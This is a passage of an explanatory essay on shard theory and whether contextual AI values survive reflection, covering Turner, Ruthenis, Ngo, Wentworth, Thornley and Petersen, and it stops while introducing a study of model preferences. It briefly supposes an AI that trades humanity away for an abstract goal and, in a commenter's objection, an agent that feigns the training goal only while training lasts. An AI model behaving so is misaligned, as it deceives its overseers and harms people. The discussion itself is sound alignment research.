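# Do contextual values survive reflection? The dispute over shard theory and value coherence

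## What value shards are and why reflection might change them

Shard theory is a hypothesis about what values are and how learning produces them. Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, set it out in a series of online essays in 2022. On their account, many learned influences, which they call shards, shape a person's decisions. Each shard is active only in some situations, and there is no master goal from which all the person's other goals follow. Turner and Pope expect artificial agents that learn from reward to acquire values in much the same way.

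People also examine and revise their own values and ways of deciding, a process usually called reflection. Someone might work to drop a bad habit, or decide that two ambitions will not both fit into one life. A very capable AI system could presumably reflect more than any person. Some writers on AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, expect that enough reflection would turn a collection of shards into a single objective. Turner thinks an agent could become more consistent and still care about the same things.

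### How reinforcement builds a shard

A value shard starts with a reward. In an example from CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a person sees a friend smile and the brain's reward circuitry responds. Credit assignment, the step in learning that traces a reward back to the thoughts behind it, then strengthens those thoughts, such as the decision to visit the friend or the idea of telling a joke. The result is a friendship-shard, a leaning towards spending time with the friend when the friend is nearby.

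Usually several shards are active at once, and Turner and Pope describe their influence on plans as bidding. A juice-shard makes a person more likely to adopt plans that lead to juice according to their world-model (their internal picture of how their surroundings work). Other shards may make the same plans less likely. A shard that loses too often weakens and may die out.

Shards also affect which plans come to mind. Pope illustrated this in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP with the example of someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building. People think first of firefighters rescuing her. They do not think of the building exploding and throwing her corpse out, although that would also get her out. Pope says having values includes both this bias in what people imagine and the ability to compare two plans and prefer one.

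Turner and Pope argue that people learn most of their values, because the genome cannot specify them directly. A fear of death, for example, has to attach to the concept of death, which a brain forms during life, in a location the genome could not have fixed in advance. Critics point to twin studies, which find that political attitudes and many biases are partly heritable. Defenders reply that mathematical skill is heritable too, though genes probably do not encode it directly. Genes might instead affect how fast some brain regions learn or how their wiring starts out. The heritability findings are therefore compatible with shard theory, but they are not evidence for it. The dispute about reflection assumes only that agents have many context-bound values, wherever those values came from.

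### The candy example

Turner's most detailed illustration, from an essay of November 2022, is a person who values candy. Turner imagines a candy-shard made of a few thousand small rules and writes out three of them, which in plain words are:

1. If candy appears at the centre of the visual field, grab it.
2. If hunger is above 50 and sugar level is below 6, and the half-formed plan of the moment brings candy within reach, give the planner the subgoal of getting candy.
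3. If someone says "candy" and hunger is above 20, salivate.

The rules and numbers are invented to illustrate what sort of thing a value might be. Turner treats a person's way of deciding as a policy, a function from mental contexts to actions, and a shard as a piece of the circuitry that computes this function. The three rules fire when their triggers occur, and the person ends up with candy more often than chance would explain, even though none of the rules measures how much candy there is in the world or ranks possible futures by it.

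If rule 3 were deleted, the person would no longer salivate at the word, but would still grab candy on sight and plan detours to the sweet shop. Anyone who knew this person would still say they like candy. The same is true of many other changes, such as lowering the hunger threshold from 20 to 14 or changing the trigger word to "sweets". The value is the combined effect of thousands of rules, so no single rule is essential to it.

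Some changes do destroy a value. If a surgeon replaced the concept of candy with the concept of a flower throughout a person's candy shard, that person would eat flowers when hungry. A person who never again entered a situation that triggered the shard would not eat much candy either. The factors Turner considers important include whether the core concept stays roughly intact, how many situations activate the shard and how strongly, and how often those situations arise. This is a lenient standard for a value's survival, and the later disagreement is partly about whether it is too lenient.

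### What goes wrong when shards conflict

Suppose the candy lover also cares about healthy teeth. Every afternoon, the sight of candy at the supermarket checkout triggers the buying rules, and the shopper buys a bag for two dollars. At home, the candy is out of sight in a pocket and the toothbrush is in view, so concern for teeth outweighs the desire for candy, and the shopper throws the bag away unopened. Without the purchase, the shopper would still have no candy and equally healthy teeth, but would have saved two dollars.

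This is a dominated strategy, meaning the agent could have followed another that better satisfied its own preferences. Coherence is consistency among an agent's choices that keeps it from working against its preferences in this way.

Discussions of coherence usually involve utility functions, which assign higher numbers to preferred outcomes. An agent is an expected utility maximizer if its choices can be described as picking the option with the highest probability-weighted utility. Roughly, according to a family of results called coherence theorems, either some utility function describes what a system does or the system is wasting resources.

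An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has circular preferences. It will pay a little for each swap and end up where it started, with less money. No utility function fits these preferences, because A would need a higher number than itself. Preferences that depend on context need not cause such waste. *Why Subagents?* (John Wentworth, 2019) describes a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, and Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. No single ranking of the cities fits, but a ranking that treats "New York, reached from Washington" and "New York, reached from Philadelphia" as separate states does, and the traveller wastes nothing. So an agent is not incoherent just because a shard is active in some situations and not in others; the waste at the checkout comes from one shard undoing what another has just paid for.

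An agent that reflects on this has a reason to change something. It could stop buying candy, keep buying it and eat it on Saturdays, or lose its taste for candy. Each change would end the waste, so coherence alone gives no reason to prefer one, but they would have very different effects on the candy-shard.

Shard theorists accept that reflection can remove values. Turner describes a man who is kind everywhere except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. When he is elsewhere, he knows this about himself, so he avoids the house and tries to get rid of its influence. Pope said on the AXRP podcast that people endorse some parts of their own planning more than others. For example, a programmer might happily take a pill that made JavaScript come more easily than Python, but would be much more wary of one that affected whether they were a good person. In both cases, the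 person judges which values to keep by using other values they already have.

### Wrapper-minds

The extreme end point that people have in mind is called a wrapper-mind, a system in which a single fixed goal sits in the outermost loop and determines which abilities to use and when. Such a system might contain an excellent chess routine, but the outer goal determines whether the system plays chess at all, and nothing the system learns from playing can change that goal. In June 2022 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist complained in *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (2022) that writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI) kept taking this design for granted, and a week later named it in *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022).

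In nostalgebraist's view, humans are not wrapper-minds. Their goals change over time and they often welcome the change, yet they are the standard example of general intelligence. A footnote in the earlier essay clarifies that the objection is to fixed preferences rather than consistent ones, since an agent could be perfectly consistent today and have different goals next year.

One commenter, lc, described a wrapper-mind in a few lines of code, as an endless loop that queries an oracle for the computer instruction that will lead to the most paperclips and then runs that instruction. Pope agreed that this would work given such an oracle, but doubted that training would produce a planner so cleanly separated from its goals. Pope thought a system trained to pursue many goals would, by default, have many goals. The argument that reflection merges shards relies on agents acquiring general-purpose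 search, a planner that accepts any goal and looks for actions to achieve it.

The worry about wrapper-minds is Goodharting, which means optimizing an imperfect measure so hard that it stops tracking what it was meant to measure. If a powerful system's fixed goal leaves out something people care about, nostalgebraist expects the system to push that thing to whatever extreme suits the goal. Avoiding the wrapper structure would not be enough to make a system safe, though, because a system whose goal changes can also be dangerous. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, imagined a machine that maximizes paperclips until it sees a walrus wearing a hat and then maximizes staples.

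### Three questions that the debate runs together

When people argue about whether shards survive reflection, they are often arguing about different things:

- Will the agent's choices become consistent enough for a utility function to describe them?
- Will the agent contain an explicit goal that it maximizes in every situation?
- Will the agent still care about the things it first cared about?

The comments on nostalgebraist's second essay show how easily consistent behavior is taken to imply a single built-in goal. Vladimir Nesov, laying out the standard reasoning without endorsing it, wrote that "Consistent decision making seems to imply wrapper-minds". Turner asked why it should. Another commenter, interstice, gave a good reason why it need not. A mature civilization of humanlike minds might bargain its way to an arrangement so efficient that, from outside, it behaves like a maximizer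 of a single goal, even though it contains no such goal. Interstice compared this to physics, where physicists can calculate a ball's path moment by moment from Newton's laws or find it by minimizing a quantity called the action. The difference matters in practice if interstice is right that a small mistake in an explicit utility function would be far more destructive than one in the design of the humanlike minds.

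Describing an agent with a utility function may also imply little about the agent. Charlie Steiner remarked in the same thread that a programmer can build changing values into a system, and that the result is still equivalent to some fixed goal. Pope accepted that a person could maximize expected utility, and described this as a negotiated balance across all of the person's diverse values. Such a person is very different from a paperclip maximizer, even though the same mathematics describes both.

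We can't tell whether an agent has kept its original values just by checking whether it has an explicit goal. An agent whose single goal is to maximize a weighted sum of candy eaten and teeth kept, in every situation, would still have both of its old concerns. And a candy-shard that is always outweighed by other shards may fade even if the agent never reflects or acquires an overall goal.

People may disagree about whether a value has survived even when they know all the facts. In an essay, nostalgebraist imagines a parent who claims to love a child no matter what, but stops claiming this after learning of a machine that could turn the child's mind into Napoleon's. Nostalgebraist takes this to show that values, like beliefs, have to be open to revision. In a comment on the essay, Turner said that the value had not changed at all, because the love was only ever active in certain contexts and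 the parent now describes it more accurately. People who accept different readings can still agree completely about what the parent will do.

The main positions come from three essays. In *Value Formation* (15 November 2022), Thane Ruthenis argues that reflection merges shards into one objective, and that the agent then stops caring about the original goals. In *Why Not Subagents?* (22 June 2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue, without relying on shard theory, that a committee of subagents gains by turning itself into a single utility maximizer. Their argument concerns the agent's choices and leaves open whether anything inside the agent represents the resulting utility function. Turner's main text, the November 2022 essay with the candy example, argues that an agent can become more consistent and still keep what it cares about. Turner did not write it as a reply to Ruthenis, but in comment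 threads Turner praised Ruthenis's attempt to make the process precise and strongly disagreed with the claim that everything tends towards a wrapper-mind.

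## Ruthenis: reflection merges shards into one objective

Ruthenis thinks shard theory is basically right about how values begin. *Value Formation* disagrees with it about what happens later, once an agent can study its own shards and ask what they are for.

### From shards to goals

The model begins with an agent that some simple process improves in small steps. The process might be evolution, the brain's reward circuitry, or gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers. Such a process cannot look ahead, so it makes only changes that help immediately.

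The agent has a world-model, which Ruthenis draws as a web of causes and effects with nodes for things at every scale, from atoms to spiders. It also has a set of heuristics, each a function h: M → A from some part M of the world-model to some set of actions A. For example, a heuristic might take in the belief that a spider is nearby and push the agent to back away. Ruthenis counts every heuristic as a shard, even one for folding blankets, although a shard that weak would have little influence.

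Fixed rules aren't enough in a complicated enough world, so training eventually produces general-purpose search. The search takes the agent's world-model and a problem, which specifies target values for some of the model's nodes. It returns the actions that would bring those nodes as close to their targets as the agent can manage. The same procedure can plan a chess game or a trip to the shops.

Ruthenis gives two reasons why training wouldn't point this search straight at reward, though in principle it could. The agent may have no concept of what its training rewards, just as Stone Age humans had no concept of genes. And if the search alone controlled the agent, all the information in the shards would be lost. Suppose a camper tenses up at crunching noises in a dark forest. The shard responsible contains useful information about predators, but the search can't access it, so the camper only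 feels alarm.

So the agent has to study its shards from the outside, by noticing when they fire and what happens next, and by imagining how they would respond in other situations. The camper might remember that an animal once attacked after noises like these, and conclude that the alarm is for avoiding ambushes. With that goal in mind, the camper can do things the shard never could, such as pitching the tent away from a noisy waterfall or warning a child who has never been in a forest.

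The goal an agent infers in this way is usually close to what the shard directly controls. Shards for playing chess refer only to chess, so the agent concludes that their purpose is to win at chess, regardless of why it learned the game.

At first the shards direct the search. For example, a person in pain can think about little except how to stop it. As the search improves, it starts to choose its own problems based on the goals it has inferred, and the shards gradually lose control of it.

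### Merging and trading off

The agent now has a long list of goals, each tied to a context. Ruthenis calls shortening that list "value compilation", and it involves two quite different operations.

The first is a merger. Suppose one shard keeps a quantity x near some target, another does the same for y, and together they happen to keep a third quantity, z, within a narrow range. The agent guesses that z was the point of both and starts pursuing z directly. The new goal is about as strong as the two old ones combined. If the world later changes so that holding x and y steady no longer controls z, the agent stops holding them steady.

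Ruthenis's example is a vain man who grew up rich and learned to love expensive cars and silk pillows. On reflection, he decides that he really values objects that signal high status. He still enjoys the cars and pillows, but only as status symbols, and he would happily swap them for yachts and champagne. The swap would have made no sense to him as a child. Ruthenis fears that an AI system might come to see humanity as one example of something more abstract, and trade humanity away in the same way.

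The second operation is a trade-off between goals that have no common purpose. Turner asked what compilation would mean for an agent with one shard for diamonds and another for ice cream. Ruthenis answered that these would not merge, and that the agent would instead work out how much of one it would give up for the other, then pursue a weighted sum of the two.

The weights come from activation strengths, or how strongly each shard influences decisions. Ruthenis assumes that a shard's activation rises as things get further from its target, and proposes that the agent minimize the expected total activation. Suppose someone wants to spend ten hours a week with friends and fifty at work, but has only fifty-four hours. If each missing hour with friends adds three units of activation and each missing hour of work adds one, the best plan is ten hours with friends and forty-four at work, for a total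 of six units. Spending four hours with friends and fifty at work would total eighteen. Turner thought this was an odd thing for an agent to minimize. Ruthenis replied that the argument requires only that shards favor some states of the world over others, and admitted having no general rule for resolving conflicts.

One goal may always lose to another. For example, a smoker's concern for health might completely suppress the desire to smoke. If that desire came from an earlier merger of goals, the agent can split it back into them. Ruthenis suggests that if the smoker wanted to relax and to feel cool, a stylish fidget toy could satisfy both desires.

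As with the candy and the teeth, a trade-off keeps the old concerns, except any that are always outweighed. The threat to the original values comes from merging goals, so the reasons to expect an agent to merge its goals matter more than the reasons to expect it to become consistent.

### Reasons to merge

Ruthenis thinks reflection merges shards mainly because an agent whose shards keep taking control from one another will defeat its own plans, like a shopper who buys candy and then throws it away. But a fixed weighted sum of the shards' values would prevent this waste just as well as a merger.

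Another reason is speed. Ruthenis writes that an agent that consciously ran through a long list of context-bound rules would take so long that someone could club it and take its food. But reflexes are faster than any deliberation, even about a single abstract goal. Ruthenis accepts this, and expects a mature agent to choose its broad plans deliberately and leave the details to habit. For example, someone who decides to make coffee doesn't plan each muscle movement.

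The best reason is that broad goals carry over to unfamiliar places. In an alien civilization, a person who knows only the norms of one small culture would be lost, but someone who wants to satisfy others' preferences could work out what the aliens prefer. Turner replied that most of what people care about isn't internalized norms, and that shards such as "go home" or "make people happy" should already work in many environments. Nor is it clear why an agent would have to drop its old goals. It could add the broader goal, use it where the old ones give no guidance, and follow the old ones everywhere else.

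Turner pressed a version of this point, asking why a shard that values humans would ever support plans in which people die. Ruthenis answered that in an advanced agent the shards have less power than the search's interpretation of them. If the shard for valuing humans had some gap, such as indifference to torn-off thumbs, and another shard valued cruelty, the search would find the gap and build a compromise around it. Even a flawless shard might lose out to a clever merger that seemed logical to the agent.

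Shard theorists expect a different kind of takeover, in which shards the agent already has gain control. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* lists nine theses that the commentator LawrenceC proposed as the core of shard theory, including "Agentic shards will seize power". Ruthenis instead expects a goal that no shard had before to take over.

### Spiders, deontologists and other complications

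The order of merging can change the result. Ruthenis imagines a person with three equally strong attitudes: they like looking at spiders, they like learning about spider biology, and they want to flee when a spider is close. They live somewhere with few spiders and good internet access, so only the first two attitudes are active, and the person merges them into "I like spiders". Then they move to a country full of spiders and discover the fear. They might settle on liking spiders from a distance, or they might suppress the fear because it conflicts with a value they already hold. If all three attitudes had been active from the start, the result might have been "spiders are kind of neat, but they freak me out".

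The outcome depends on whether the merged value is already established when the fear appears. Adding up activation strengths doesn't explain the difference, since two likings outweigh one fear in either order. Ruthenis suggests that people who live with a merged value for a while form a new shard around it, which takes the reinforcement that would have maintained the older shards. An AI system whose weights no longer change might be able to undo a bad merger and try again, so the order might matter much less.

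People can also undo mergers. Ruthenis describes someone who loses their faith, remembers that they cared about God partly for a sense of purpose and partly for the company of other believers, and looks for both elsewhere. This works only if the original concerns survived the merger in some form.

Ruthenis also allows that the process may never reach a single goal and might end with a short list of values that don't fully fit together. The process can also go wrong, for example when someone adopts an ideology that promises to skip the work of figuring out what they value. Some shards can affect the process itself, either by blocking any line of thought that ends in hating one's friends or by stopping compilation at a certain point, leaving some inconsistency. Ruthenis thinks this is how people become deontologists, who follow moral rules such as "don't kill" even when breaking one would save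 more lives.

That exception is large, because if a shard can halt the process in people, it could do so in an AI system, and Ruthenis thinks AI systems are as likely as people to have such shards. In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis doubts that developers could use one to protect humanity, because installing it would take as much control over the system's mind as aligning it perfectly. A later comment by Ruthenis was more hopeful, saying that copying whatever stops deontologists from going further seemed promising at first glance.

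### Is there a planner apart from the shards?

Ruthenis's account depends on a planner that can examine the shards and then act without them. A commenter on Turner's candy essay, defending shard theory, denied that such a planner exists. On this view, planning consists of shards running repeatedly, with each output becoming part of the next input, much as a language model writes a paragraph by running the same network repeatedly.

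Ruthenis offered the case of someone who fears spiders and agrees to sleep in a haunted house to win a bet. They never picture the night in detail, so spiders don't come to mind and the fear doesn't stop them. They wake with a spider on their nose. A person who explicitly knows that they hate spiders can check every plan for spiders. The commenter agreed that people can learn to make such checks, but argued that finding spiders in a plan won't put anyone off unless they have some aversion to spiders, which the commenter thought was the old fear.

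In reply, Ruthenis borrowed the example of a person who feels sick but still orders a cake for next week, knowing they will want it by then. Some higher-level shard seems to act on a prediction of the appetite while the appetite is absent. Ruthenis expects a system like this to take over more and more of an agent's planning. The example shows that people can plan around desires they aren't feeling, but the person has a reason to order the cake only because they expect to want it again.

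*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports newer experiments on planning in Qwen-3 language models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Models that plan contain internal features for a word they have not yet written, such as "accountant", and those features cause them to write "an" rather than "a" before it. This ability increased with model size. So these models do plan ahead without writing the plan out, but preparing for a particular word is much more limited than a search that accepts any goal. The features could equally well belong to the single network of shards that the commenter described.

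### Can an agent maximize a shard?

In the candy essay, Turner called literally maximizing a value a "type error". A shard need not score outcomes, so there may be no number to maximize. Trying to make the candy-shard's neurons fire as hard as possible would probably lead to some strange input that activates them rather than a life with plenty of candy.

Ruthenis replied that the agent would instead maximize the value of a node in its world-model. For example, a child might have a shard for working hard and a node that represents how hard they are working. If the child notices that the shard's activity tends to raise the node's value, they can decide that a higher value is better, or that it should stay above some level, and plan for that in any context. An agent can maximize a node's value, so this answers the charge of a type error.

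It doesn't explain why the child would draw that conclusion. The commenter pointed out that the child has only observed something like "When I'm at school, I feel a tug towards staying quiet, and I think about how I'm working hard." Many goals fit that observation, including working hard only at school. Ruthenis called this a good catch and admitted being unsure what mechanism would produce the broader goal. This gap is serious because a contextual value would become a global one in the step from "this shard fires at school" to "I should work as hard as possible everywhere."

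### Do people abandon their early values?

Ruthenis expected that a kind person who values not killing, cheering people up and being a good friend would combine these values into utilitarianism (the view that one should maximize total welfare) and perhaps go to extremes over it. A commenter asked how many children with those values actually give them up as adults, and guessed that few do, even among the philosophically minded. The commenter thought many self-described utilitarians wear the theory as "attire" and make nearly all their decisions as they did before adopting it.

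Ruthenis agreed that this describes most people, but thought such people were poor models for a superintelligence, which would take its conclusions seriously. Ruthenis considered effective altruists and members of the online rationalist community better models because they try to act on abstract arguments. The commenter doubted that even these groups change their motivations much, rather than adding new justifications on top, but neither side offered data.

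The commenter also questioned whether merging would serve the values an agent starts with. Someone who values time with their family would not spend years ranking all possible worlds before going home to see them. And an AI system that wanted a successor could copy itself exactly instead of risking a new mind whose single goal might be slightly wrong. Ruthenis granted that compiling values would be hard and risky for a young agent, but argued that it should be easy for a superintelligence, which would have no reason to hold back if having one goal made it more effective. However, the two disagreed partly about whether an agent that still has many goals would judge having one to be more effective.

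### The argument from diverse training

By December 2022 Ruthenis had come to think that a collection of shards would not choose to merge, and that training would have to give the agent a drive to merge them. Ruthenis explained why training might do this in a short essay defending wrapper-minds, posted at the end of that month.

In a narrow environment, an agent can do well with shards that merely tend to produce what training rewards (R). But if training moves the agent through many very different environments, some of them entirely new, any proxy for R will differ from R somewhere. The agent will do badly there, and training will correct it. Ruthenis concludes that only an agent that explicitly aims at R can do well everywhere. In some environments, resources are so scarce that pursuing any other goal seriously hurts the agent's performance, so training removes the other goals too.

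One commenter objected that a clever agent with a completely different goal could work out what R is and pursue it for as long as training lasted. It would score as well as a real R-pursuer, so training would not select against it. The commenter also thought the argument was circular, because whenever training produces something other than an R-pursuer, a defender can answer that the environments weren't diverse enough or the training wasn't strong enough. This reduces the argument to the claim that selecting hard enough for an R-pursuer will produce one.

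Ruthenis at first replied "Well, yes", and described real training as an approximation to an ideal process that would determine R completely. After another round, Ruthenis replaced that framing with a weaker claim, that in a world too varied for any fixed set of shards, an agent needs a way to generate new ones as it goes. The commenter agreed, but saw no reason why existing shards couldn't use such a generator when needed. By then, Ruthenis was undecided whether the generator would be a fixed outer goal or emerge from the shards together. The circularity objection succeeds against the original argument, but the weaker claim is compatible with shard theory.

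### Ngo's value systematization

The AI researcher Richard Ngo described a very similar process in *Value systematization* (2023). An agent systematizes its values when it comes to see them as special cases of simpler, broader values, much as physicists now see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo thinks shard theorists overlook how much this can change an agent. Someone who deeply values honesty might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever it helps.

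Ngo, though, thinks simplicity competes with conservatism, the wish to keep the values one already has. People mostly systematize their moral values and rarely feel an urge to systematize their taste in food. Ngo suspects that AI systems may systematize less than people do. Human brains are more limited in size and data than artificial networks, so people need simple values more. But gradient descent tends to favor simple solutions, and developers often strengthen that tendency, which could lead AI systems to systematize more. Values can also become narrower, as when someone who wanted a successful career comes to care only about one particular ambition. Ngo agrees that all this is very speculative.

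A comment under Ngo's essay withdraws much of the case for merging. Ruthenis almost certainly wrote it, because it sets out the earlier model in the same notation. On this newer account, an agent that values X, Y and Z has no clear reason to start caring about a simpler value W instead, even if it discovers that W would generate all three. It might use W as a shortcut when planning, but it would keep checking that the shortcut still served X, Y and Z. For example, an agent that loves Alice and Bob might work to improve the whole economy, but it would still be doing so for Alice and Bob. People do drift towards their abstractions, on this account, because they forget which values were the original ones, but an ideal agent would not. If so, the vain man's indifference to his old cars is a human failing and doesn't show how a more capable mind would reflect.

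Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to preserve exactly. Many people believe that it is right to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, that it is wrong to push someone onto the tracks to stop the trolley, and that using a lever is morally no different from using one's hands. These judgments conflict, and a person who holds them may have no settled way to choose between them. Ruthenis answered that such people do eventually choose, so their values must already carry some weights. Ngo thought this misdescribed deontologists, who have rules rather than quantities to maximize, and who resolve conflicts between rules through moral philosophy that systematizes their values.

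## Wentworth: subagents gain by becoming one utility maximizer

In *Why Subagents?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that a system made of several agents can avoid waste without having a utility function. Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argued that such a system would do better if it acquired one. The subagents in both essays each have their own utility function and are more sophisticated than shards. If the later argument also works for shards, an agent could have a reason to become a single maximizer even if its shards have no common purpose to discover.

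### A committee that nobody can exploit

The 2019 essay describes a two-member committee that has a pizza and will swap it only if both members agree. One wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and a pizza with both toppings would suit them both. The pepperoni lover vetoes swapping a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, and the mushroom lover vetoes the reverse.

The committee's preferences are incomplete: it neither ranks the two pizzas nor treats them as equally good. An indifferent agent would be willing to swap them back and forth for free, but this committee keeps whichever it has. Nobody can take its money through a cycle of trades, because it never accepts a trade that makes a member worse off. Wentworth argued that any preferences without cycles, over a finite set of options, match those of some committee of utility maximizers with vetoes.

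Wentworth's main real-world example was a financial market. What a market as a whole will buy depends on how wealth is spread among its traders, which depends on earlier trades. The traders never spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so the market has no preference between one distribution and another. Wentworth suspected that people are similar, and bet that a complete brain scan would more likely reveal several negotiating optimizers than a single one.

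### The contract

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later persuaded Wentworth that this picture left out the agreements committee members can make with each other, in addition to accepting or refusing trades. Wentworth returned to the point in 2023 because the philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that would let people shut them down.

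In the new example, John and David share a pizza and receive random offers to swap it. They accept an offer only if both prefer the new pizza. Their utilities are:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom even when those two swaps would have got them pepperoni.

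Wentworth and Lorell call preferences like these strongly incomplete, meaning that a system prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them. Here, the system prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either one. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give anchovy the same value as both mushroom and pepperoni, while giving pepperoni a higher value than mushroom.

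The 2019 committee doesn't have this problem. Its only unranked pair is pepperoni and mushroom, so a utility function can give them the same number. Wentworth and Lorell show that this works whenever preferences have no cycles and no strong incompleteness, because the options then form a single ranking with ties.

John and David can escape by each giving up a veto. John would accept anchovy in place of mushroom, and David would accept pepperoni in place of anchovy. Whether this helps both of them depends on how often each swap comes up. Suppose they start with mushroom 20% of the time and anchovy 80% of the time, and then get one offer, equally likely to be anchovy or pepperoni. If they dropped both vetoes entirely, they would end up with pepperoni half the time, and David would refuse because his expected utility would fall from 2.7 to 2.5.

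The solution is to randomize. John gives up the veto completely, while David gives it up with a probability of only 1/4:

| | With vetoes | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 10% | 0% |
| Pepperoni | 10% | 20% |
| Anchovy | 80% | 80% |
| David's expected utility | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| John's expected utility | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Anchovy is as common as before, and all the mushroom has become pepperoni. The general proof works the same way. C becomes more common as the system accepts more swaps from A to C, and less common as it accepts more swaps from C to B. Both effects are continuous, so some pair of probabilities for accepting these swaps leaves C as common as before and turns some of A into B. Strongly incomplete preferences are therefore unstable, because the system can always gain by changing them.

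In this example, the contract makes the pair act like one agent that counts David's utility twice as heavily as John's. Such an agent gives mushroom a score of 4 and both pepperoni and anchovy a score of 7, so it avoids mushroom and has no preference between the other two. David and John still have the same tastes as before, and both expect to do better. In the terms of Ruthenis's value compilation, this is a trade-off between goals rather than a merger.

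The proof establishes a ranking of options, but it doesn't show that the agent maximizes expected utility. A commenter pointed out that expected utility also requires independence, which roughly means that mixing the same third possibility into two gambles shouldn't change which one an agent prefers. Wentworth replied that they hadn't looked into this much.

### Could shards sign it?

John and David both gain only if they sign before they know which pizza they will start with. If they start with mushroom, John can expect 2.5 under the vetoes but only 2 under the contract, so he would want to back out. The members therefore need some way to bind themselves to the contract.

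They also need similar beliefs about which offers are coming, or there may be no probabilities that look good to both. And they have to agree on how to share the gain. If David's chance of giving up the veto is anywhere between 1/8 and 1/2, neither is worse off than before, but David prefers a lower chance and John a higher one.

Commenters on *Why Not Subagents?* doubted that these conditions usually hold. One cited the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that a buyer and a seller can't always reach a deal that would benefit both when only each of them knows what the good is worth to them. Another raised irreversible choices, such as which of two castaways gets the only place on a rescue boat. Wentworth accepted that the argument weakens if one of the necessary trades can never happen. The system then loses nothing by completing its preferences, but it may not gain anything.

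Wentworth and Lorell also challenged the view, held by most economists, that real markets don't behave like a single utility maximizer. If that view is right, they argued, someone could get rich by arranging the missing contracts. But if few people do, the reason may be that such contracts are expensive to arrange.

Shards should have little trouble sharing beliefs, since all the shards in one mind draw on the same world-model. Contracts are much harder. A candy-shard made of rules like "if candy is in view, grab it" can't evaluate an agreement about next month's shopping, and it may not even be active when the agent makes the agreement. Someone who resolves at home to stop buying candy, with a toothbrush in view but no candy, has made a rule that gives the candy-shard nothing in return. At the checkout the candy-shard is active again and may well break the rule. Shards also bid for plans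 rather than vetoing them, so a strong shard can push through a plan that a weaker one opposes.

Something other than the shards could arrange the deal. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or gradient descent might shape the preferences of an agent that doesn't look ahead. Training that penalized wasted money, for example, might weaken the habit of buying candy and throwing it away. A reflective agent could also predict what each of its shards would want and plan a fair compromise. But while John and David each have to agree to their contract, the pizza argument doesn't guarantee that training or a planner would be fair to every shard.

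### Avoiding waste without a single ranking

Thornley thought the argument counted against one way of making decisions, not against incomplete preferences themselves. John and David follow what he called a myopic veto rule. They refuse any trade that either of them dislikes, without considering what might come next.

Thornley proposed an alternative called the Caprice Rule. An agent following it rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence would end with something at least as good for every member and better for at least one. It then chooses arbitrarily among the sequences that remain. If John and David have mushroom and know that they can swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni, they won't stop at mushroom, though they still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

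An agent that can't look ahead might miss the pepperoni, but it would never know it had missed anything. Thornley compared this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. In either case the agent has no reason to complete its preferences, although Thornley agreed that a designer who looks further ahead might want to complete them.

Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answered that agents can treat an uncertain trade as a gamble. If there is a 50% chance of a later offer of pepperoni, an agent that accepts anchovy now is taking a gamble between keeping anchovy and perhaps getting pepperoni. It can compare whole gambles as it compares pizzas. Wentworth also noticed that the agents in Thornley's examples would lose nothing by completing their preferences. Thornley admitted that this was still a problem, since someone relying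 on gaps in an agent's preferences wants the agent to keep them.

Sami Petersen formalized the idea in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Petersen's agent considers whole plans and picks any acceptable plan that no other acceptable plan beats, whether the other plan is available now or was available earlier. Petersen proved that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when uncertain about the future. This refutes the claim that only a utility maximizer can avoid dominated strategies.

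Petersen then asked whether a long series of choices would gradually push the agent into a complete ranking anyway. This can happen to some extent when the agent comes across options it had never imagined. But Petersen proved a limit for cases where the options fall into groups and the agent can compare any two options within a group but none across groups. However many choices the agent faces, the number of options among which it still chooses arbitrarily never falls below the number of groups.

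Everyone ranks cheese below both anchovy and pepperoni, so cheese is comparable with each of them even though anchovy and pepperoni aren't comparable with each other. The pizza menu therefore isn't divided like this, and Petersen's limit doesn't apply to it. The limit probably doesn't apply to most people's values either, since almost anyone can name a disaster worse than all their ordinary options.

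Wentworth replied that Petersen's rule just completes the preferences at the start. Once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as if it had a complete ranking that fits the plan. In the pizza example, for instance, if John and David can randomize, any plan that can't be improved for one of them without hurting the other also maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities.

Petersen answered that picking a plan doesn't show a lasting preference. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the hay, and an observer can then predict where it will end up. But the mule might choose water next time. The mule isn't indifferent either, because an indifferent mule would always go for the hay if someone added a little more of it, and this one might still choose water.

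By the end of the exchange, Wentworth was mainly asking whether a capable agent of this kind would still show gaps in its actual choices, as Thornley's shutdown proposal requires. The exchange didn't settle that question, but Petersen's proof shows that an agent can stop wasting resources without committing to one permanent set of trade-offs.

### Are more capable language models more consistent?

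If more capable agents do tend to become consistent, language models might show signs of it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked the models which of two events they preferred, presenting each pair in both orders, and then looked for a utility function that would predict the answers.

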